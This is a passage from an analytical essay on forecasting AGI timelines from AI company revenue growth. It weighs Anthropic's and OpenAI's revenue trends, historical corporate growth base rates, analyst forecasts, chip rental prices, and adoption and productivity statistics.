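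Limited computing power may force such a fall. One reply to Larsen noted that Anthropic's computing power would only roughly triple in 2027, so tenfold growth would require more than three times as much revenue from each unit of it. The same reply had implied that tenfold growth would be hard in 2026, and its author admitted surprise when Anthropic tripled its revenue in the first quarter alone. Still, the constraint gets tighter as revenue grows. CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* reports that New Street Research, a brokerage, expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 by the end of 2030. Revenue of $53 billion in 2026 is about $11 billion per gigawatt. To earn $10 trillion from 30 gigawatts, Anthropic would need about $330 billion per gigawatt, some 30 times as much. Better chips will get more computing out of each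 gigawatt, but a 30-fold rise in four years would also need much higher prices or much more efficient models.

### Fitting revenue to capability

Schubert argues that revenue growth has shifted the burden of proof to those who expect a slowdown. People are paying more and more for AI that they use every day, and very long timelines require that growth to slow dramatically. In a comment on the essay, Yarrow Bouchard replied that a trend proves nothing without an explanation of its cause. We know from physics that a car that is speeding up will not go on to exceed the speed of light, whatever the chart of its speed looks like. Bouchard has a point about forecasts that simply extend revenue growth over time, since they give no reason for it to continue or stop.

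The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor partly answers Bouchard, because it ties revenue to ECI instead of to the calendar. Each gain of 15 points multiplies the leading developer's annualized revenue by ten:

*future revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in ECI ÷ 15)*

Each forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it reaches the AC milestone, and the group's model calculates the date when projected ECI corresponds to that revenue.

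Suppose, for illustration, that the AC corresponds to $1 trillion in revenue. Revenue would have to rise about 12-fold from $81 billion, which takes a 16-point gain in ECI. At the current 15 points a year, that would take 13 months. If a slowdown in data center building cut the gain to 10 points a year, it would take 20 months.

The fit implies that revenue grows 10x a year, since ECI rises by 15 points a year. The group instead assumes a median of 5–7x, because the fit leaves out other things that have driven revenue. A company can raise its sales by giving customers more of its computing power and research less, or by charging a higher margin, but it can't keep doing either forever. Even if the computing split and margin stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI. At 5–7x a year, the next tenfold rise in revenue would take about 18 to 21 ECI points instead of 15,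 which would move the illustrative date from 13 months to between 16 and 19.

Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of about 4.6x a year in the third quarter of 2026, which ended after the group published this estimate. That is just below the group's range and supports the downward adjustment. One quarter is weak evidence, but the unadjusted 10x would have been much further off.

The weakest part of the anchor is its estimate of the leading developer's revenue when it reaches the AC. Nobody has observed an AC, so this figure is a guess, and at 5x growth a year a tenfold change in it moves the date by 1.4 years. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's update that if several companies have models of similar ability, competition could hold prices down while capability keeps rising. The leading developer could then reach the AC with less revenue than the fit implies. Another reader objected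 that a company can sell much more use of its models without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders, in which case revenue would reach the threshold before the AC arrives.

### Whether large revenue implies AGI

The extrapolations assume that revenue of a certain size could only come from AGI. It is much easier to believe that a company with AI that could do any job would soon have enormous revenue, unless it kept the AI for its own use or rivals quickly matched it. But a company might earn $10 trillion with less capable AI. The world probably spends a sum of that order on engineers, doctors, lawyers and similar experts, and AI could take over much of that work while remaining poor at manual labor or at improving itself.

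Large sales alone are also weak evidence of what a company can do. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year, mostly by reselling goods that people would have bought elsewhere. Most AI revenue, by contrast, is new spending, though some could come from replacing older software and services.

Defenders of Larsen's argument reply that a merely useful AI could not bring in $10 trillion, because a company earning that much would have to sell to nearly every industry, and an AI that lacked any important human skill would be shut out of some of them. A critic answered that today's models, slightly improved, might earn $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy. A defender accepted this and narrowed the claim to a company that reaches $10 trillion by 2029. That company, the defender argued, would not have had time to build products for every industry on top of slightly better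 models, so it must be selling something close to a replacement for human professionals.

The revised argument is stronger, and it requires a forecaster to consider the date when choosing a revenue target. Revenue of $10 trillion would be strong evidence of AGI in 2029 but much weaker evidence in 2040. Smaller totals are weaker evidence at any date. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion in 2027 and models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That makes the lower part of Larsen's range a poor sign of AGI.

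### Whether the argument is circular

If only AGI could earn a company $10 trillion, then someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance must give that revenue by 2028 at most a 10% chance. Extending a revenue trend to $10 trillion gives them no reason to change either number. One critic compared Larsen's argument to seeing a puppy double in size within a few weeks, projecting that it will become gigantic, and concluding that it must be a mutant because only a mutant could grow that large.

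One reply is that we have seen many puppies grow up and all of them stopped growing, whereas no earlier technology could in principle do everything that people do. Another reply is that the argument is about speed, since revenue growth measures how quickly AI is becoming more useful and "AGI" is only a label for where that leads.

Both sides are partly right. The $10 trillion figure is a prediction, so it cannot be evidence for the assumption it rests on, but the likelihood rule does apply to Anthropic's ninefold revenue rise in ten months, which was observed. To take invented numbers, someone who starts with a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, and thinks such growth is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't, should move to 25%. The circular argument reaches a much stronger conclusion because it assumes the trend will continue.

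### How fast companies have grown before

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, give the strongest historical case for a slowdown in *Bayes and Base Rates*. They compared OpenAI's projection that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year, with every five-year period from 1950 to 2024 in which a US public company started with sales of $2–5 billion in today's money. Average growth across these 18,897 periods was 7.0% a year, and no company had grown at 108%. OpenAI later projected that revenue would rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or 72.7% a year. No company with initial sales of $6.5 billion or more had sustained that rate for five years.

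New evidence can't change a base rate of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Mauboussin and Callahan therefore suggest a small starting value, such as 1 ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of cases. With 18,897 cases, that is about 0.005%. To reach even odds from there, a forecaster would need about nine independent observations, each three times as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail.

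That starting value is probably too low. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, and overlapping periods from the same company are far from independent. The sample also includes every industry, so most of its companies grew much more slowly than OpenAI has recently. Mauboussin and Callahan themselves would raise the odds because of ChatGPT's rapid adoption and OpenAI's growth of about 250% in 2025.

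Anthropic may soon become the first exception. Its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion puts it in the $2–5 billion group. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects revenue of $53 billion in 2026. If Anthropic reaches that, it would need to grow only about 36% a year over the next four years to average 108% a year from 2025 to 2030.

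For larger companies, the most useful comparison is growth from $10 billion to $100 billion. In October 2025, Epoch AI found seven US companies that had done this in the past 50 years within about a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the median growth rate was 1.3x a year. Outside the US, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years. Only three companies with revenue above $10 billion had more than doubled it in a single year without relying on mergers: Nvidia, which did so twice, the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere. Gilead's growth came from a new drug and Cheniere's from a price spike, and revenue at both fell within two years.

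Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, so the historical limit on how fast a company can grow at this size no longer holds. What happened to earlier fast-growing companies after their growth spurts is still relevant. Epoch AI found four US companies whose annual revenue grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years. Only Google later reached $100 billion, and the other three, Moderna, Uber and Cheniere, have not passed $40 billion.

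FutureSearch argues that the historical limit on revenue growth has been rising. Microsoft took 28 years to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance six. But this list includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a company is to get there, and inflation alone makes $100 billion easier to reach now than it was in 1990. The trend is a reason to give less weight to companies from the 1950s and 1960s, but we can't infer from it whether growth of several-fold a year can continue beyond $100 billion.

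Mauboussin and Callahan returned to these questions in May. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) accepts that past results don't make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable. It also notes that there have been many disruptive technologies since 1950, and that most of the companies with the fastest sales growth got it by buying other companies. AI would have to be different from all those technologies for its revenue to reach $10 trillion on a 3x path. It may well be, but company history can't show that, so the belief has to rest on evidence about AI.

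### What financial analysts expect

Banks and brokerages began publishing detailed revenue forecasts for Anthropic when it prepared to sell shares in late 2026. All of them expect growth well below 3x a year. Hindustan Times reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $636 billion for 2030 and that William Blair, a bank that did not work on the sale, forecasts $414 billion. New Street expects $505 billion. These forecasts imply growth of 1.7x to 1.9x a year from $53 billion in 2026. OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for $446 billion in 2030, up from an expected $35 billion in 2026, which is also about 1.9x a year.

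Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos* gives more years of Goldman's forecast for Anthropic's revenue: $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and over $600 billion in 2030. Revenue grows 2.6x in the first year, about 1.8x in each of the next two and 1.4x in the last. Each year's logarithmic growth is on average about 72% of the previous year's, close to the 70% in the example above. If this slowdown continued after 2030, which Goldman does not forecast, Anthropic's revenue would level off at roughly $1.6 trillion.

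If Anthropic met Goldman's forecast and OpenAI met its own target, their combined revenue in 2030 would be about $1.1 trillion, under 1% of world output. Constant 3x annual growth from August 2026 would give them a run rate of about $7 trillion by mid-2030. Investors' expectations seem closer to the analysts' forecast. The share sale was set to value Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, and a company heading for $10 trillion in annual revenue would be worth far more.

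Analysts' forecasts are still limited evidence against short timelines. Goldman was selling the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic, but forecasts made with the same incentives, such as Anthropic's 2025 projection for 2028, have already proved far too low. Analysts also tend to base forecasts on what they can check, such as contracts for computing capacity. New Street's 30 gigawatts would limit revenue even if models became much more capable.

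Results for 2027 will do little to show whether Anthropic's revenue is growing 3x a year or following Goldman's forecast. Growth of 3x would take revenue from $53 billion to $159 billion that year, compared with Goldman's forecast of $136 billion, and one strong quarter could open or close that gap. By 2029, the two paths reach $1.4 trillion and $442 billion.

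## Deciding how much of the growth comes from better models

AI revenue will keep tripling each year only if whatever has driven it so far continues. If customers spend more because models keep improving, growth can last as long as the improvement does. If growth comes mainly from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to more users and uses, it will slow once most potential users have adopted them. To tell the two apart, a forecaster can start by splitting revenue into three terms:

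*revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use*

AI companies usually measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For a subscriber, the price per token is the monthly fee divided by the number of tokens used.

A more capable model can raise every term by winning customers who had no use for the last one, taking on longer tasks for existing customers, and selling for more per token than an old model would. But customers also arrive because a colleague recommended a product, usage grows over months as firms connect a model to more of the software where it could help, and a company can raise its prices without improving anything. So besides knowing which term grew, the forecaster has to estimate how much it would have grown if models had stayed the same.

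### One year's growth, worked through

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.7x in 2025. Neither company publishes enough to break that figure down, so everything in the first column except the 4.7x is an assumption. The other two columns cover a hypothetical 2025 in which no company released a more capable model.

| | With new models | Same models, same prices | Same models, prices halve |
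|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Use per customer | 2.35x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Price per token | 1x | 1x | 0.5x |
| Revenue | 4.7x | 2.4x | 1.2x |

Because the terms multiply, the share of growth that comes from better models is a ratio of logarithms. If prices had held, it is ln(4.7 ÷ 2.4) ÷ ln 4.7, or 43%. If they had halved, it is 88%. The estimate roughly doubles depending on which hypothetical price is assumed, and that assumption can't be checked against data.

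Some evidence supports the first column's constant price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that average prices stayed fairly stable through 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2–4 per million tokens written. But the price of any fixed level of ability fell sharply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5x to 10x a year for a given benchmark score, and Epoch AI found rates from 9x to 900x a year depending on the task. Average prices stayed stable because customers kept moving to better models.

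Without better models to move to, customers would have paid less, though probably not five times less. Companies rarely cut the price of a private model already on sale. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than private models with similar scores, but they made up only about a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices of the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years, while prices of flagship models did not fall steadily. A halving of prices within a year is therefore near the high end of what is plausible. Lower prices would also have attracted more use. If customers had responded by using 40% more, revenue would have grown 1.7x and better models would account for about two-thirds of the growth.

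### One adoption curve or many

New products tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. You and Bye think both progress and diffusion have mattered, and that the important question is whether each new level of ability starts its own S-curve. As an invented example, suppose spending on chat assistants will level off at $100 billion a year and spending on coding agents at $300 billion. If coding agents bring new spending, the total levels off at $400 billion, and the next capability raises it again. If customers instead cancel their chat assistants to pay for coding agents, the total levels off at $300 billion.

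Revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving today, because many firms have barely begun to use the current ones. In You and Bye's scenario, where models stop improving when revenue is $300 billion, revenue still roughly triples, which is about one year of growth at recent rates. The spread of existing models could therefore explain strong revenue growth in 2027, but hardly revenue of $10 trillion.

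### Two jumps that look like thresholds

Revenue has twice grown much faster than models seemed to be improving. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years, and it took in about $28 million that year, including ChatGPT's first month. Its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a similar threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then went from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

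Steady progress can produce a jump like this. A coding agent that often fails needs so much checking that it saves little time, but a somewhat more reliable one can be worth using all day. Todd estimates that Anthropic's agents can do an hour-long coding task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person, so there is a strong reason to use them for everything once their work is good enough. It is also easier to credit the model for the coding jump than for ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT gave the public a free chat window as well as a better model, whereas Claude Code had already been on sale for about half a year when Opus 4.5 came out.

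Growth slowed after both jumps, though OpenAI's 3x growth in 2024 was still far faster than a mature company's. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again. Anthropic's growth was slower still in the third quarter.

You and Bye name two possible future thresholds: agents that can take on large projects, and agents that automate office work outside coding. Two jumps three years apart are too few to predict when the next will come, but a forecaster can calculate how much difference one would make. If revenue grows 3x in an ordinary year and 10x in a year with a jump, it grows 27x over three ordinary years and 90x if one of those years has a jump. One extra jump therefore brings any revenue target forward by about a year.

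### Growth with other causes

When two companies grow at different rates, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one becomes a larger part of the total. Todd noted that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. If OpenAI grew at a constant 3.5x a year and Anthropic at a constant 10x from their revenue at the start of 2025, combined revenue would grow 4.5x in the first year, 5.7x in the second and 7.4x in the third. Combined revenue actually grew 4.7x in 2025 and was growing at a pace of 6.3x by September 2026, so this effect may explain most of the apparent acceleration.

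In the spring of 2026 Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing 10x a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's pace. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth was much closer to OpenAI's usual pace. One quarter isn't enough to settle the question, particularly as Anthropic was short of computing power, but a forecaster who extends the two companies' combined acceleration is assuming that Anthropic will speed up again.

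AI companies can also increase sales by using more of their computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to serving customers, and that the share is now at least half. A change of that size would double sales even if the models didn't improve. Anthropic's share was under a third in the first half of 2026, so it could roughly triple its sales if it gave up research and training.

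Profit margins can have an even larger effect:

*revenue per dollar spent on serving customers = 1 ÷ (1 − margin)*

Dwarkesh estimates that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on its Fable model. That triples revenue per dollar of cost, from $1.67 to $5. If Anthropic's revenue grew 10x next year on 3x the computing power, and the share sold to customers and the price of computing stayed the same, its margin would have to reach 94%, which Dwarkesh finds implausible. A rising margin can partly reflect progress, since customers pay more for a model that is clearly better than the alternatives. But it depends on a company's lead over its rivals, which can shrink while every model improves.

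Subsidies also distort the figures. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, current pricing suggests that AI companies are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. Cheap flat-rate plans encourage use that customers would not pay full price for, so usage overstates the value of AI. When the subsidy ends, revenue per token rises even though the model is the same. This began to happen in 2026. According to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, OpenAI began charging by the token for its coding tool, Codex, in April, and GitHub and Windsurf tightened the limits on their coding tools at about the same time. Some of the growth in coding revenue since then may come from higher prices.

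Supply limits have the opposite effect because they hide demand. A company that has run out of chips earns the same whether ten or a hundred customers are waiting. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, attributes outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI to the chip shortage.

So far the two companies have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had 15–20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years, and they can then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

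Growth in that supply may slow too. Dwarkesh breaks the yearly tripling into 1.4x from better chips, 1.2x from new factories and 1.8x from AI taking factory capacity away from phones and other devices. The last of these will start to run out by the end of 2027, and the other two together give only 1.7x a year. More efficient chips and software partly make up for this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6x.

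### Why fitting revenue to ECI cannot settle the question

The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor relies on the fact that revenue and ECI have risen together. But anything that grew steadily over the same years would fit revenue about as well. A fairer model includes time as a separate cause:

*log₁₀(revenue) = a + b × ECI + c × years*

Here *b* is the effect of better models and *c* is the effect of everything else that grows with time, including diffusion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the best ECI score rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since late 2024, so each year adds 14*b* + *c* to the base-10 logarithm of revenue. If revenue grows 10x a year, that sum is 1, but the data can't determine *b* and *c* separately. The growth could come entirely from better models (*b* = 1/14, *c* = 0) or entirely from other factors such as diffusion (*b* = 0, *c* = 1), and both versions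 fit the past equally well.

If ECI gains slowed to 7 points a year, the first version would forecast 3.2x revenue growth, while the second would still forecast 10x. The AI Futures Project's lower assumption of 5–7x allows for other causes of growth, but the size of that allowance is a judgment.

The fit can separate the causes of growth only if the pace of capability progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found one such change in April 2024, when ECI began rising about 90% faster. The logarithmic growth rate of combined revenue was 37% higher in 2025 than in 2024, as expected if better models drive growth. However, Anthropic's growing share of the total would have produced nearly all of that increase by itself.

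### Evidence that can separate the causes

Price changes help separate the effect of price from the effect of better models, because the model stays the same while its price moves. Several companies often sell the same open model, so Demirer and colleagues compared those companies' sales as their prices changed from day to day. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. When they ignored differences in quality between models, the estimate was only half as large, because better models cost more and sell more. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, compares different models without removing this bias, and reports that a 10% lower price goes with 0.5–0.7% more use.

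The response of the whole market must be smaller than 1.1%, since many of a cheap seller's new customers come from other sellers of the same model. So falling prices probably reduce total spending on AI in the short run, and revenue has grown despite them. Demirer and colleagues add that the response may be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

Because companies release their models on different dates, a second test is whether a new model raises total use or only replaces an older one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found both patterns within a single month. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell and use of rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, gained users without visibly taking them from other models.

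In the later and larger study by Demirer and colleagues, total use on OpenRouter mostly followed its existing trend through successive major releases. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model. This pattern favours diffusion as the cause of short-run growth, though many small effects from frequent releases would also look like a smooth trend. The pattern also helps explain why a better model may bring in no extra money at first. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for 3.7, so a customer who switched and used the same number of tokens paid nearly the same.

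These results cover only part of the market, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. A large new customer joining on the day of a release would also distort the comparison. The releases came before the coding boom of 2026, so the results can't show whether Opus 4.5 was different.

Comparing companies gives some evidence of how much better models contribute to growth. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate grew more than threefold. Subtracting Anthropic's run rate from the combined total leaves OpenAI at about $25 billion, up only about a fifth since January. Both companies were selling to the same kinds of firms in the same months, so general enthusiasm for AI would have lifted both. The gap suggests that something specific to Anthropic mattered, probably its coding models. The comparison exaggerates the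 effect if customers left OpenAI for Anthropic, because each switch reduces OpenAI's revenue as well as adding to Anthropic's.

### When revenue understates the best models

Even after separating out the other causes of revenue growth, a forecaster can underestimate model progress from revenue when a company holds back its best model. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026 and announced it on April 7 without making it generally available. On Anthropic's version of ECI, Mythos was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6, which the company had released about two months before the announcement.

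The revenue anchor gives a rough estimate of the error. Six months of progress is about 7 ECI points, which corresponds to 2.9 times as much revenue if revenue grows 10x for every 15 points. A forecaster who inferred Anthropic's best model from its sales that March would have been about half a year behind. The delay is shorter once a model is on sale, at least among developers. Fradkin found that use of a new model settles within a few weeks.

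The gap could widen just as AI becomes most useful for AI research. Chips that run a model for a company's own researchers cannot serve customers at the same time. If the research became valuable enough, the company would keep more chips for itself, and its revenue growth would slow while its progress sped up. The October 2026 finding that unreleased models were speeding up Anthropic's research makes this a practical concern. Slower revenue growth is therefore weaker evidence for long timelines if the company is also moving computing power from customers to research.

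### Chip rental prices as a cross-check

AI companies need chips whether they sell their models or use them internally, so the price of renting chips reflects both uses. Todd reasons that, as AI improves, this price should rise towards the value of the work that one more chip can do. An AI equal to a human remote worker might be worth about $50 an hour, a typical American office wage. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rented for about $2 an hour when Todd wrote, and he estimates that it can run about ten workers at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. Dwarkesh similarly calculates that a chip that could replace one software engineer would be worth more than $250,000 a year, or about $28 an hour. Rents are still far below either figure, so chips are not yet priced like human professionals.

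GPU rents have recently risen, however, after historically falling about 30% a year as better chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year H100 contracts, which reflect actual deals better than advertised prices do. The contract price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If it had fallen at the usual pace, it would have been under $1.50.

Advertised GPU rental prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's rate for H100s booked in advance rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, and that the cloud company Runpod raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price of the newest chips was $5.45 in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. This comparison exaggerates the rise because the mix of chips and sellers changed over the period. The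 median for chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and prices for older chips fell.

Part of the increase came from the supply side. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices had soared by early 2026, so makers of AI servers raised their prices and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new data centers. But Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing power has kept growing about 2.5x a year since 2024. If supply problems were the only cause, it should have fallen below its trend as prices rose. Since prices rose while supply kept growing, demand must have grown faster than supply.

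Some of that demand comes from companies training future models with investors' money, so high rents partly reflect hopes about AI instead of what it can do today. Dwarkesh also concedes that forecasts of lasting scarcity have often failed, because high prices lead people to find substitutes or produce more. If H100 rents keep rising after memory gets cheaper and new data centers open, each chip is probably doing more valuable work, even if AI companies' sales have slowed. If rents go back to falling 30% a year while sales keep growing, it's more likely that companies have found more customers for abilities that already exist.

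## Reading usage figures and economy-wide productivity statistics

Usage figures help a forecaster work out whether AI companies' revenue is rising because more people use AI or because each person uses it more. They also cover free use, which brings in no revenue. Productivity statistics measure whether this use lets people produce more.

### Users

OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had over 800 million in October 2025, so the count grew roughly 1.5x in a year. Google counts monthly users of its Gemini app, which passed 1 billion in October 2026, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is also growth of about 1.5x.

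An app's monthly total is larger than its weekly total because it includes people who open the app only once or twice a month, so Gemini's weekly total must be below 1 billion. The companies report both figures themselves, and they count a person who asks one question the same as one who runs coding agents all day.

User counts also have a ceiling. About 6 billion people use the internet, and at 1.5x a year OpenAI would reach all of them in four years. Growth has already slowed a lot from nearly 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, when ChatGPT went from 100 million to 800 million weekly users. A forecaster who looked only at user counts would conclude that AI was losing momentum, even though revenue growth was speeding up.

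OpenAI's revenue run rate rose 2.3x between January and the end of September 2026. Its user count probably grew no more than 1.5x in those months, so revenue per user rose by at least half. As the number of users nears its ceiling, revenue growth has to come from more use per person or higher prices.

### Tokens

Token counts can keep rising even when the number of users doesn't. Rijo reports that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers and businesses, up 40% in three months. At that pace, the volume would be 3.8 times as large after a year.

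More tokens do not mean proportionally more value. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13x a year, and as tokens get cheaper, people use them for tasks that were not worth paying for before. Agents also use many tokens rereading the same files and writing out reasoning that no customer sees.

Anthropic (2026) found only a loose link between tokens and value in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Work conversations that matched a marketing manager's tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those that matched an editor's, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations that matched a pharmacist's tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

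### Firms and workers

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses about their recent use of AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using AI at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Two other measures from about the same time are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same survey but weights each firm by its number of employees, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a separate survey of individual workers.

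| What is counted | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |

The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. The worker figure is higher still, probably because some people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it. All three are based on a yes-or-no question, so a firm where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as one that uses AI for all its customer service. Surveys elsewhere ask different questions and cover different firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys only businesses with at least ten employees, and found that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

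The American series also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether a firm used it in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025, and about 18% said yes to the new one at the end of the year. Joining the two figures would make adoption appear to double in six months, whereas Allen found that it grew 68% over a whole year under the old wording.

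Firms have become better at predicting their own AI adoption. TechInformed reports figures from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were.

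The rise from 18% to 21% is an increase of about one-sixth, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Most of the added revenue must therefore have come from heavier use by existing customers. Most American firms still don't use AI, so adoption could spread much further.

### Delegated work

Anthropic also measures how much of a task people hand over. In the June index, a classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post, for example, typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and a single prompt in Claude Code.

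Much of this gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A rise in delegation can therefore come from a new product as well as a better model, so forecasters should not treat all of it as progress in capability.

Use is heavily concentrated in a few occupations, though it is spreading. Computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that people in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. These figures describe Claude's users, who are far more likely than workers overall to be programmers, so they probably overstate how much work people delegate across the economy.

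### Code commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. Coding agents often sign the commits they make, so outsiders can count signed commits in public code, and AI companies sometimes publish the share of commits made by agents in their own code. The public count misses private code and unsigned work, and a commit can change one line or ten thousand.

The share also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. Suppose engineers write 100 lines a day and their agents write 900, so the agents' share is 90%. If the agents then write twice as much, total output nearly doubles but their share rises only to about 95%.

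A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that a company could do without its engineers, which is what the AC milestone requires. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to build but only 20% of those about how to build it. Total output, unlike a share, isn't capped at 100%. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google teams using a new Gemini model shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, though the extra code didn't necessarily add 35% more value.

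### From use to output

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, staff directed six hours of AI agent work for every hour they worked themselves. They followed the same employees over time and found that output, including code per person and sales closed per salesperson, rose as people adopted new tools. But employees may try new tools when they have more to do, and few firms use AI as heavily as Anthropic.

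Output rose much less than agent hours did, because people have to direct and check the agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, the agents were active for a little over one hour per employee hour.

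Elsewhere, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. In November 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, which came to 1.4% of the hours of all workers, including non-users. A year later, 41% of workers used AI. If they saved the same share of their hours, that would come to about 2% of all hours. Coding agents have probably raised the saving since then.

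Time saved may not turn into extra output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, taken in 2023 and 2024, to official records of their pay and hours. Workers with AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, yet the study ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on either earnings or hours. The records do not include output, so workers may have produced more without being paid for it, or may have used the saved time to work less hard.

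Managers also reported little change. Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and published the results in February 2026. Around 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. All these surveys came before the coding boom of 2026.

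Newer surveys are more favourable, but their samples are less representative. In Anthropic's June index, 86% of about 9,700 Claude users said that AI had made them faster. The sample left out infrequent users, and most people who found Claude useless would have stopped using it. The 86% could also include workers who save only ten minutes a week.

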